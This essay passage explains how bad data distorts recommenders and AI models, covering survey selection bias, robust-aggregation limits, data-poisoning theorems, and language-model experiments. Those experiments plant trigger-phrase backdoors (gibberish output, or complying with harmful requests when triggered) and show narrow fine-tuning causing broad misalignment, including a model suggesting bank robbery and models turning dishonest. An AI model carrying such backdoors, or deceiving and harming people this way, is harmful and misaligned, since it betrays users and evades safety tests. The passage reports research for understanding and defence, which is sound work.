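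These rules put new videos at the greatest disadvantage. Suppose a new video would settle at 4.8 stars if enough people rated it, and competes with the established one at 4.6. If its early ratings also average 4.8, it needs more than 30 of them to overtake the established video under the shrinkage rule above, and 45 under the pessimistic rule. Under strict pessimism it may never get them, because the recommender doesn't show it and so collects no ratings. Cief and colleagues describe the underlying imbalance, in which recommenders log some items more often because they recommend them more often. A platform can collect the missing ratings by reserving a small share of displays for new videos, at least on subjects where a bad video does little harm.

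Shrinkage also requires choosing whose average to use. If 20 speakers of a minority language give a video an average of 4.8 stars, shrinking toward the platform's average, which reflects the general audience's tastes, lowers the score to 4.51. Using an average of 4.5 for videos in that language would lower it only to 4.69. Separate averages are fairer to small groups, but each rests on fewer ratings, and promoters with enough fake accounts could shift a small group's average more easily than the whole platform's.

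A recommender can also be too suspicious of unanimity. Medical bodies agree about many vaccines, and a recommender that treated all agreement as a sign of manipulation would discount some of its best-supported claims. It can distinguish real agreement from manipulation only by looking at how the agreement arose, for example whether agencies in different countries analysed their own records. Someone who wanted to bury the doctor's talk could also buy obviously fake praise for it, so that the platform would demote it. A recommender that ignores suspicious reviews and relies on its other evidence about the talk is harder to exploit in this way than one that demotes the video.

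The recommender's caution should vary with the subject. If a misleading cooking video does only 0.5 units of harm and an accurate one does 1 unit of good, the threshold drops from three quarters to one third, and the recommender can show the video even if it only half trusts the reviewer who called it accurate.

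## What mathematics proves about learning from bad data

The calculations above required a figure for how reliable the data were, such as the probability that a reviewer is honest, but platforms often don't have one. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how wrong a result can be when nobody can tell the good records from the bad, either because the data omit people whose records would change the result or because some contributors lie.

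### Selection bias and the size of a dataset

The star survey described earlier, which 380 of 10,000 viewers answered, gave an average of about 3.6 stars instead of the true 2.3. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for errors of this kind. Let *f* be the share of the population that the data record, *σ* the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and *ρ* the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. Then

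recorded average − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The correlation *ρ* measures the selection bias. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to be in the data, and zero if the answer makes no difference to who is included. The second factor shrinks as the data cover more of the population and reaches zero when they cover everybody. The third is large when people's answers vary a lot.

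The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each person, *R* is 1 if the data include that person and 0 if not, and *G* is the person's answer. The recorded average is the average of *R* × *G* over the whole population, divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and *σ*, and dividing it by *f* gives the formula. The formula holds however people came to be in the data, but it assumes their recorded answers are true, so it covers selection bias but not false answers.

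In the star survey, *f* is 0.038, *σ* is 0.9 and *ρ* is 0.282, which gives the error of 1.28 stars, or a squared error of 1.64. A single randomly chosen viewer's rating would have an average squared error of 0.81, so it would be a better estimate of the average than the survey's 380 answers.

A correlation of 0.282 is large, but in a big dataset even a tiny one does serious damage. Suppose that exactly half of a film's viewers found it helpful. When the platform asks, 1.05 percent of these viewers answer, compared with 0.95 percent of the others. The platform hears from 1 percent of viewers, and 52.5 percent of the answers are favourable, which is 2.5 percentage points too high. The correlation between answering and finding the film helpful is only 0.005. Yet a random sample of just 400 viewers would typically be off by 2.5 points too, so the platform's data are worth no more than those 400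 people. In general,

size of an equally good random sample ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) *ρ*²)

With 1 percent of answers recorded and a correlation of 0.005, the effective sample size is 404, whatever the size of the population. The platform would have 10,000 answers for a film seen by a million people and 2.3 million for a film seen by 230 million, but either set would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

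Meng took these numbers from the 2016 American presidential election. A large online survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting one's choice, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely than others to report it. By a rough guess, all the polls combined reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic margin for the polls was about 5 points. Meng writes, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Large surveys of vaccination later went wrong in the same way.

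Random sampling works because it keeps *ρ* tiny. When who answers is purely random, *ρ* is typically around 1/√*N* in a population of *N* people, or about 0.00008 for the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016. Meng compares this to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the pot well, one spoonful is enough, however big the pot. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing makes *ρ* shrink as the population grows.

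Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the survey alone, because it has no answers from the people who didn't respond. Meng suggests using an estimate from a similar study whose true result later became known, as happens after an election. A platform can also weight the answers. If it knew that people who distrust vaccines answered the star survey one time in five and everyone else one time in 50, it could count each five-star answer 5 times and each two-star answer 50 times, and recover the true average of 2.3. If it wrongly believed that everyone else answered one time in 25, it would get 2.5. Weights often reduce the error, but Meng thinks estimated weights have almost no chance of making *ρ* as small as random sampling would in a large population.

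Big datasets can still be the better choice. Meng compares records that cover 80 percent of a population with a survey that approached 1 percent of it and had a 60 percent response rate. The records give the better estimate if their *ρ* is less than about 26 times the survey's.

The formula applies to population averages. Recommenders use these constantly, such as star ratings and average watch times, but they also predict what individuals will do, a harder problem that Meng leaves to a second paper. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the formula to machine learning more widely.

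### One liar among five raters

Five people rate the doctor's talk, and the log records 4, 4, 5, 5 and 1000. The mean is 203.6, while the median, the middle value, is 5. If the last person had typed a million, the mean would be 200,003.6 and the median would still be 5.

The two averages differ because ratings pull on them differently. The mean is the number with the smallest total *squared* distance to the ratings, so a rating pulls harder the further away it is. The median has the smallest total plain distance, so every rating pulls equally hard and a liar gains nothing by exaggerating. This idea underlies many methods of robust aggregation, which combine people's data so that a limited number of bad contributors can move the result only a limited distance.

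### Why honest disagreement gives liars room

Even the best robust method leaves some error if honest people disagree. Suppose 100 people rate the cover-up film, and the platform knows that up to ten of them may be lying but not which ones. Ninety give it one star and ten give it five. If the ten five-star raters work for the promoters, the honest average is 1. If they are sincere and ten of the one-star raters work for a rival, the honest ratings are 80 ones and 10 fives, which average 1.44.

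The platform has the same hundred ratings in both cases, so any fixed method gives the same answer in both. Because the two honest averages are 0.44 apart, that answer must be at least 0.22 away from one of them. Answering 1.22 keeps the error to at most 0.22, and no other calculation can guarantee a smaller error.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, give the general proof. Let *N* people contribute, of whom *P* may be lying (fewer than half), and let honest values lie within a distance Δ of some central value, which can be set to zero. Suppose that *N* − *P* people report −Δ and the other *P* report +Δ. If the *P* people who reported +Δ are the liars, the honest average is −Δ. If they are honest and *P* of the others are lying, the honest average is

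(−Δ(*N* − 2*P*) + Δ*P*) / (*N* − *P*) = −Δ + 2*P*Δ/(*N* − *P*)

The two averages are 2*P*Δ/(*N* − *P*) apart. Any single answer misses one of them by at least half of that, so no method can guarantee an error below

*P*Δ / (*N* − *P*)

In the original notation, where *f* is the number of liars, this is *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*). When Δ is 2 stars, as it is on a scale from one to five, ten liars among 100 people give the 0.22 found above.

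The bound grows with Δ because liars can hide only among values that an honest person might report. If every honest viewer would give the film one star, Δ is zero, and the platform can safely throw out the ten fives. When honest opinions run from one star to five, a paid five looks just like a sincere one. Throwing out unusual ratings doesn't solve this, because it would remove an honest minority. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the same point about language models, which learn to continue a piece of text. Honest people would finish "vaccines are" in many ways, so a propagandist's ending does not stand out.

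An error of 0.22 stars on one film is tolerable, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more worried about large models, whose training averages lists containing one number for each parameter. If honest people's lists vary by about one unit in every number, Δ grows with the square root of the list's length. With a trillion parameters and one liar in a thousand, no method can guarantee a result whose squared distance from the honest average is below a million. They call one in a thousand extremely optimistic, since Facebook reported removing 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

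The figure of a million makes the error seem larger than it is. The error is a distance of a thousand, while honest lists may be a million from the centre. Spread evenly over the parameters, the error would change each one by only a thousandth of a unit. The harm depends on whether liars can concentrate the error on the parameters that matter to them.

### Poisoned data and poisoned gradients

Each record in the data has a gradient, which is a list with one number for each parameter. The number shows how fast the loss on that record would rise if the parameter increased slightly. Training averages these gradients at each step and uses the result to adjust the parameters.

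In federated learning, people's records stay on their own devices, and each device sends only a gradient. An attacker who controls a device could send any list of numbers as its gradient. Researchers have studied such gradient attacks for years. Some considered them unrealistic, because an ordinary user of a platform can supply false data but usually can't send false gradients.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions a dishonest user can steer a model as effectively with false data as with false gradients. They study personalised systems, in which each user has their own model and a penalty pulls these personal models and one shared model towards each other. If a user could steer the shared model to a chosen target with false gradients, they could bring it as close to that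 target as they liked with false data, and vice versa.

Anyone with a false dataset can easily work out the gradients it would produce. An attacker can also turn false gradients into a false dataset, as long as the gradients settle to a steady value. In that case, there is some personal model that would affect the shared model in the same way. The attacker can get the system to learn that personal model by supplying a large enough dataset that fits it, because a system that reliably learns what honest users prefer will learn a liar's pretended preferences just as reliably.

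The proof assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. The system must also be able to recover any user's preferences to any desired precision, given enough honest data from that user. The training steps must stay the same size, and the false gradients must converge to a fixed value. Simple statistical models can meet these conditions. Neural networks, which most large recommenders use, do not have convex losses, so the equivalence is unproven for them.

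Where it holds, the bound on averages also applies to companies that collect raw data and do all the calculations themselves. False data can be harder to catch than false gradients, since the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and show that every calculation was correct. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that systems should train only on cryptographically signed data. A signature proves who supplied the data, but not that the supplier is sincere. On matters of opinion, an attacker can always claim to hold an unusual view, and the researchers point out that a platform that discards unusual views will also silence real minorities.

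They also tested a simple protection, which is to make the penalty grow with the plain distance between a personal model and the shared one. The usual penalty grows with the squared distance, so a user with an extreme personal model pulls very hard on the shared model, as the rating of 1000 pulled on the mean. Using the plain distance puts a fixed maximum on each user's pull. In their experiments, this stopped attackers from moving the shared model wherever they liked.

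### More parameters, more room for poison

Limiting each record's influence can still fail to protect a model from poisoned data if the model has too many parameters. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves this for two standard models, linear regression and logistic regression. Linear regression predicts a number, such as minutes watched, by multiplying each feature of a case by a weight and adding up the results. Logistic regression turns such a sum into the probability of a yes, such as a click. The weights are the parameters, and *D* is their number. The training data consist of *H* honest records and *P* poisoned ones.

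Without any defence, one poisoned record can turn either model into anything the attacker wants. The record's gradient can have any length and direction, so it can cancel the gradients of all the honest records at whatever point the attacker chooses.

Two common defences limit what a single record can do. The clipped mean shortens every gradient that exceeds a set length and then averages. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, which extends the ordinary median to many dimensions. As long as honest records are in the majority, poisoned records cannot move either of these averages arbitrarily far. Hoang nevertheless proves that attackers can choose a stopping point for the whole model if

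*D* ≥ 169 *H*²/*P*²

With 100 honest records for every poisoned one, this means about 1.7 million parameters.

The exact theorem also requires that the features of honest records be equally likely to point in any direction, that *D* be at least 1,024, and that *H* be at least 6,272 × *D* × ln *D*. Then, for any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/*D*, some set of *P* poisoned records makes the defended average of the gradients zero at the target. If training reaches the target, it stops there. This holds even if every honest record has a perfect label (the answer that the model should learn to predict).

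The reason is geometric. On a flat sheet of paper, a random arrow often points roughly along a given line. In a space with *D* dimensions, an arrow's length is spread over *D* perpendicular directions, so only about 1/√*D* of it typically lies along any one of them. With 1.69 million parameters, that means only about 1/1,300 of an honest record's gradient typically points towards the right answer. The rest points sideways, in directions that differ from record to record and mostly cancel, so the honest records have a weak combined pull.

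The defence limits how strongly any one record can pull on the model, and that limit is counted here as 1. Hoang shows that in a model with *D* parameters, an honest record pulls with a strength of at most 12/√*D* on average. With an allowance for chance, all *H* honest records together pull with a strength of at most 13*H*/√*D*. Attackers can choose features that make their *P* poisoned records all pull the same way, with a total strength of *P*. They can hold the model at their target once *P* ≥ 13*H*/√*D*, or equivalently *D* ≥ 169*H*²/*P*². With 1.69 million parameters, a single poisoned record can pull at least as hard as a hundred honest records together.

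A model may become safer by ignoring information. Hoang simulated 5,000 honest records, then trained models using more and more of the records' features. The error first fell, because the models could express more of the truth, and then rose until it was worse than with no training. In one case, adding two poisoned records did great damage despite a defence that discards extreme values. The best number of features fell as the amount of poisoned data rose. Simple classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing showed the same pattern with at most 1 percent of the data poisoned.

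These simulations used different defences from those in the theorem and far less data than it requires, so the problem may be general. But Hoang inserted false gradients directly, which is easier than finding false records that produce them. The models were also tiny by today's standards.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that training would stop if it reached the attacker's target, but not that training must reach it. For the clipped mean, this difference probably matters little. Clipping the gradients of these two models has the same effect as replacing the loss with another bowl-shaped one. A point where the clipped gradients cancel is the lowest point of the new loss, so training in small steps should head towards it. No argument this simple applies to the geometric median, and training might settle elsewhere.

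The theorem also assumes very large datasets. For 1.69 million parameters, it requires about 150 billion honest records and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. YouTube, at 80 billion pieces of information a day, would collect enough honest records in two days if each piece counted as a separate honest record, but few other organisations have comparable amounts of data.

For smaller datasets, Hoang gives a variant in which *P* must be at least 728 × √(*H* ln *D*). With a billion honest records and the same number of parameters as before, attackers would then need about 87 million records, nearly 9 percent as many. With fewer than about 7.6 million honest records, attackers would need a majority, and these defences fail anyway when most records are dishonest. The large constants may come from the method of proof, so real models could be vulnerable to fewer poisoned records.

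Another condition is that attackers control both the features and the labels of their records. Hoang estimates that someone who can only change the labels of existing records does √*D* times less harm, or 1,300 times less in this example. Promoters of a vaccine film have more control, because they can upload videos made for the purpose and have fake accounts watch and like them. But the platform converts this activity into features by rules that outsiders can only guess at.

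The theorem also shows only that a harmful set of records exists for a given set of honest records. Real attackers may be unable to find it, because doing so may require knowledge that only the platform has. However, the film's promoters don't need to dictate all 1.7 million parameters. They want one video to rank higher in one kind of search, and the theorem doesn't show how much poisoned data that would take.

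Honest data are rarely spread evenly in all directions. People who watch one vaccine video tend to watch others, so their records are similar and their pulls should reinforce each other more than the theorem assumes. Many systems also penalise large weights during training, which rules out the most extreme targets.

Hoang extends the argument informally to neural networks, where he expects the danger to begin at larger sizes, but he says this has not been proved. He still suggests that models in highly adversarial settings, such as language processing and content recommendation, should not exceed billions of parameters. This suggestion goes well beyond what he proved, and experiments that poison language models are better evidence of whether he is right.

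### Similar honest data and small trusted samples

The limits are much weaker when honest people agree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite several proofs that a system can learn securely if most contributors are honest, the honest ones all draw their data from the same distribution, and each of them supplies a lot of it. Averaging then removes most of the random scatter in each person's data, so liars can do little to distort the result.

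El-Mhamdi and colleagues think that this rarely helps large models, because their users really differ. That seems right for a model that has to learn everyone's tastes, but a platform can also ask questions on which honest answers should be similar. For example, doctors who check whether the cover-up film reports a vaccine trial correctly should mostly agree, even though viewers will always disagree about how much they liked the film.

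Grouping records by account may also help. Hoang considers computing one gradient for each account and taking a robust average across accounts, so that no account gains influence just by supplying more records. He conjectures that if each honest account supplies a thousand records, a model can safely have roughly a thousand times as many parameters. He has not proved this, and the method does not prevent someone from gaining influence by opening many accounts.

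The platform can also use information from outside the untrusted data. Suppose it asks 40 more viewers, chosen at random, whose honesty it has somehow established. If the honest average for the film is 1, none of them will give it five stars. If the average is 1.44, one honest viewer in nine gives five stars, and there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of the 40 will. The platform can therefore nearly always tell the two cases apart, which it could not do at all with the original hundred ratings.

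Trusted records help even when most contributors are attackers. Untrusted data alone cannot identify a single answer in that case, because the attackers can form several groups that each look as large and as consistent as the honest one. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) shows how to combine such data with a small trusted sample. The method finds directions in which the untrusted data are spread suspiciously wide and removes the points farthest out along them, repeating this until only a few such directions are left. It then uses the trusted sample's average along those directions and the remaining untrusted data in all others.

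This works because false records that shift the average a long way must also spread the data out in that direction. A few trusted records can resolve the few directions where the untrusted data remain suspect, even though they are too few to determine millions of parameters.

Let *α* be the honest share of the untrusted data and *σ* the largest standard deviation of honest data in any direction. If attackers add false records to an honest set, the error is at most of order *σ*/√*α*. If they can inspect all the honest records and choose which to replace, the error is at most of order *σ*/*α*. With 30 percent of the data honest, these bounds are 1.8*σ* and 3.3*σ*, times a constant. One trusted record is enough for a guarantee of this order if there is plenty of untrusted data. Zhao and Wan also prove that with a small trusted sample, no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

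The gain can outweigh the large constant factor. With 1.69 million parameters and 50 trusted records, using the trusted records alone could leave an error of 184*σ*. Under the milder attack, the constants in the proof limit the combined method's error to about 28*σ* when untrusted records far outnumber parameters.

A platform that relied on this method would have to keep its trusted records secret from attackers. If attackers knew what was in them, they could make their false records a mirror image of the honest ones, with the trusted average exactly halfway between the two groups. The trusted sample would then fit both groups equally well.

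The guarantee also weakens when parameters far outnumber contributors. A large video platform has enough users for a model with millions of parameters, but no platform has a trillion users to match a model with a trillion parameters. Zhao and Wan assume that honest contributors' data come from one distribution. If honest people disagree widely, *σ* and the remaining error are both large.

In one simulation, 350 of 500 machines sent false gradients and the system had 50 trusted records. With 100 or more parameters, two earlier methods that also used trusted data failed, while the new method still worked. But the false gradients were only random noise, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle a clever attacker.

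How the platform picks its trusted people also matters. If it relies on people who volunteer to have their identity checked, *ρ* may again be far from zero, and the sample will lean towards volunteers' views. If it picks people at random and nearly all of them answer, a few hundred honest answers can be worth more than millions from people who selected themselves. Meng therefore recommends that anyone combining several sources give small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests.

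## Experiments that put false or harmful data into language models' training

The theorems don't establish how much poisoned data an attacker with one narrow aim would need, and most don't cover neural networks. Researchers have studied both issues by training language models on bad data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These experiments matter for recommenders because *PLUM*, the model that finds candidate videos for YouTube, is an adapted language model. They also matter because the woman with the vaccination appointment may read an AI-written answer instead of opening a video.

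Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and bad data can enter at either one. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a far smaller set of examples, which turn it into a helpful assistant or a specialist in some field.

### How little bad data is enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100,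 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These were meant to create a backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a hidden phrase but behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

As a control, they ran the same 300 test passages with and without the trigger phrase. They measured gibberish by perplexity. If a text has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

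perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

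Adding clean text did surprisingly little to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the extra clean data. It probably also matters that clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase. Adding more of it doesn't teach the model what should follow the phrase, so it does almost nothing to counteract the backdoor. This would fit Anthropic's charts for the 600-million-parameter model, where the backdoor took hold after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model had half, the usual or twice the usual amount of clean data.

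The results only partly support Hoang's advice to limit model size. In his theorem about simpler models, the share of poisoned records that attackers need falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 22 times as large would be vulnerable to a share 4.7 times smaller. In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents worked at a share 22 times smaller. But they also worked on the smallest model, so keeping a model small would not have protected it.

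Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor.

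Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat the cover-up film's allegation can't rely on a secret phrase, because the woman will ask an ordinary question about the vaccine. The training data already contain many correct answers to that question. Alber and colleagues tested this kind of attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the team, they planted AI-generated medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. Corrupting 0.001 percent of the data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoning.

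That share is about six times the one that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the two figures measure different things. In the gibberish experiment, researchers varied the amount of clean data, which let them show that the number of documents mattered and the share did not. A single share for one dataset can't show whether the same holds for medical falsehoods. Correct text about vaccines counteracts false text, so attackers might well need more documents as the dataset grows. These results therefore don't show that 250 web pages can change what any chatbot says about a vaccine.

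### How far does the damage spread?

Training on false or harmful data can also change a model's answers to questions outside the topics that data covers. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts into a model and found that this affected its answers to related questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, while models fine-tuned on matched control data did not. They named the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what a model's developers and users want.

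Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and looked for it outside programming. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, gave each model 44 other prompts, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

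In every field, models became misaligned when fine-tuned on incorrect advice but not when fine-tuned on correct advice. One model, fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly incorrect answers did slightly more damage on average than obviously incorrect ones, which were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Subtle errors are also the ones that someone checking training data by hand is likely to miss.

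The researchers also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding it for inaccurate replies. It too became misaligned, although it received only a score for each reply and no examples of bad answers. Recommenders also learn from rewards, so this experiment is closer to how they are trained than fine-tuning on written answers is.

To find out why narrow errors spread, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Of 2.1 million features, one they named "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on misalignment. In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate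 many sorts of characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, who also do other bad things.

Later work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an attempt to remove misalignment from Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, after training it on bad medical advice. The researchers suppressed a direction in the model's internal activity that was linked to misalignment. This worked when the direction came from the medical model itself, but misalignment rose when it came from a copy trained on insecure code. When they rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, misalignment dropped sharply.

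A developer can't tell how dangerous a dataset is by how harmful it looks. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares four datasets on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Training on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for risky financial advice and only 6.4 percent for advice on extreme sports, though the sports advice was the most openly harmful. Insecure code had almost no effect. The order was different in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), where financial advice caused the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

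The effect occurs in larger open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

These rates are hard to compare between studies. A grading model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and researchers then choose a cutoff for each score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a rate reported at a single pair of cutoffs can reflect that choice as well as real differences between models, and recalculates its own results at fifteen pairs. The training data are also artificial, since a model wrote thousands of wrong answers on request. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people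 had written, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training on narrow errors can cause broad misalignment than of how often it does.

### Does clean data dilute the harm?

Real datasets usually contain some bad examples among many good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was incorrect. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were incorrect. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75 percent and was still mild. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when only 5 percent of the data were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

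Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent were correct, and they trained each version three times. The models' moral alignment declined noticeably only when less than 25 percent of the data were correct, and in coding not at all. Accuracy in the field also fell steeply once most of the data were incorrect.

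The paper contradicts itself about smaller amounts of bad data. The abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance in the field when 10 to 25 percent of the data are incorrect, the results section calls the same effect insignificant, and the discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. Two of its three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The study is reasonable evidence that training on mostly incorrect data does serious harm, but not that training on data that are 10 percent incorrect does.

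*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that 1 percent of misaligned samples in an otherwise normal fine-tuning dataset was enough to make models behave dishonestly. This is much lower than the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues found, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can mislead a user without recommending a crime such as bank robbery. The amount of bad data that seems safe depends heavily on which harm the researchers looked for.

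Whether a test reveals the effects of harmful training data can depend on the prompts it uses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of recipes in which the fish recipes were harmful and all the others were fine. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were trained on mixtures with 10, 20 or 30 percent harmful recipes. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to general questions. When a prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes, misaligned answers appeared, and they became more common as the harmful share increased. The clean recipes had hidden the problem by letting the models learn to link bad answers to those cues. Fish acted much like the secret phrase that triggers a backdoor, although nobody had planned it as one.

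Something similar could happen to a health assistant. If most of its training data were sound but the material on one vaccine came from the film's promoters, it might answer questions on diet, sleep and blood pressure well, and would then pass a general health test. Mixing in unrelated material also helps less than one might hope. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models trained only on bad advice with models also trained on ordinary conversations. Adding the conversations did not eliminate misalignment, and it made far less difference than the topic of the bad advice.

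Developers can also train on clean data afterwards. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent. However, some kinds of misbehaviour on a broader test had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on another subject seems to have reduced the wider misbehaviour more than the insecure coding itself.

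*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a replication, raises doubts about how much such quick recoveries prove. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They tested it on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned when the researchers tried to corrupt it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. The model had apparently responded in part to this superficial difference between the datasets. The researchers tested only one model family, and their finding doesn't show that the OpenAI result had the same cause, but anyone who claims to have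 repaired a model should rule out such differences as the cause.

When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoors gradually weakened. The speed varied with how the poisoned samples had been distributed, in ways the researchers could not explain.

### Models that learn from other models' output

Bad data can also enter training unintentionally, because language models generate much of the new text on the web. A developer who collects that text trains the next model partly on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues called this danger "model collapse" in a 2023 paper and published a version in *Nature* in 2024. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) summarises their warning: models inevitably degrade when each generation is trained only on model output.

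Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. They found that it does not occur if developers keep the original data and add each model generation's output to it.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that a "model" consists of one number, an estimate of an average. The first generation estimates it from *n* real records whose variance is *σ*², so its expected squared error is *σ*²/*n*. It then generates *n* new records with the same variance around its own estimate. If the second generation uses only these, it inherits the first generation's error and adds an independent one of the same size. After *T* generations,

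error when new data replace old = *T* × *σ*²/*n*

The error grows without limit. If each generation instead averages all the records so far, the batch that arrives at generation *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the total. Its own random error then shifts the estimate by only 1/*t* as much, and contributes 1/*t*² as much to the squared error:

error when data accumulate = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*T*²) × *σ*²/*n*

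The sum stays below π²/6 (about 1.64), the number in the title of the *Universality* paper, however many generations follow. After a hundred generations, the error is 100 times *σ*²/*n* if new data replaces the old, but 1.63 times *σ*²/*n* if the data accumulates, even though only 1 percent of the accumulated records are real.

But the 99 generated batches did not reduce the error. The original real records alone would have given an error of exactly *σ*²/*n*, and a hundred batches of real records would have given one hundredth of that. The accumulated data therefore give about 163 times the error of the same quantity of real data.

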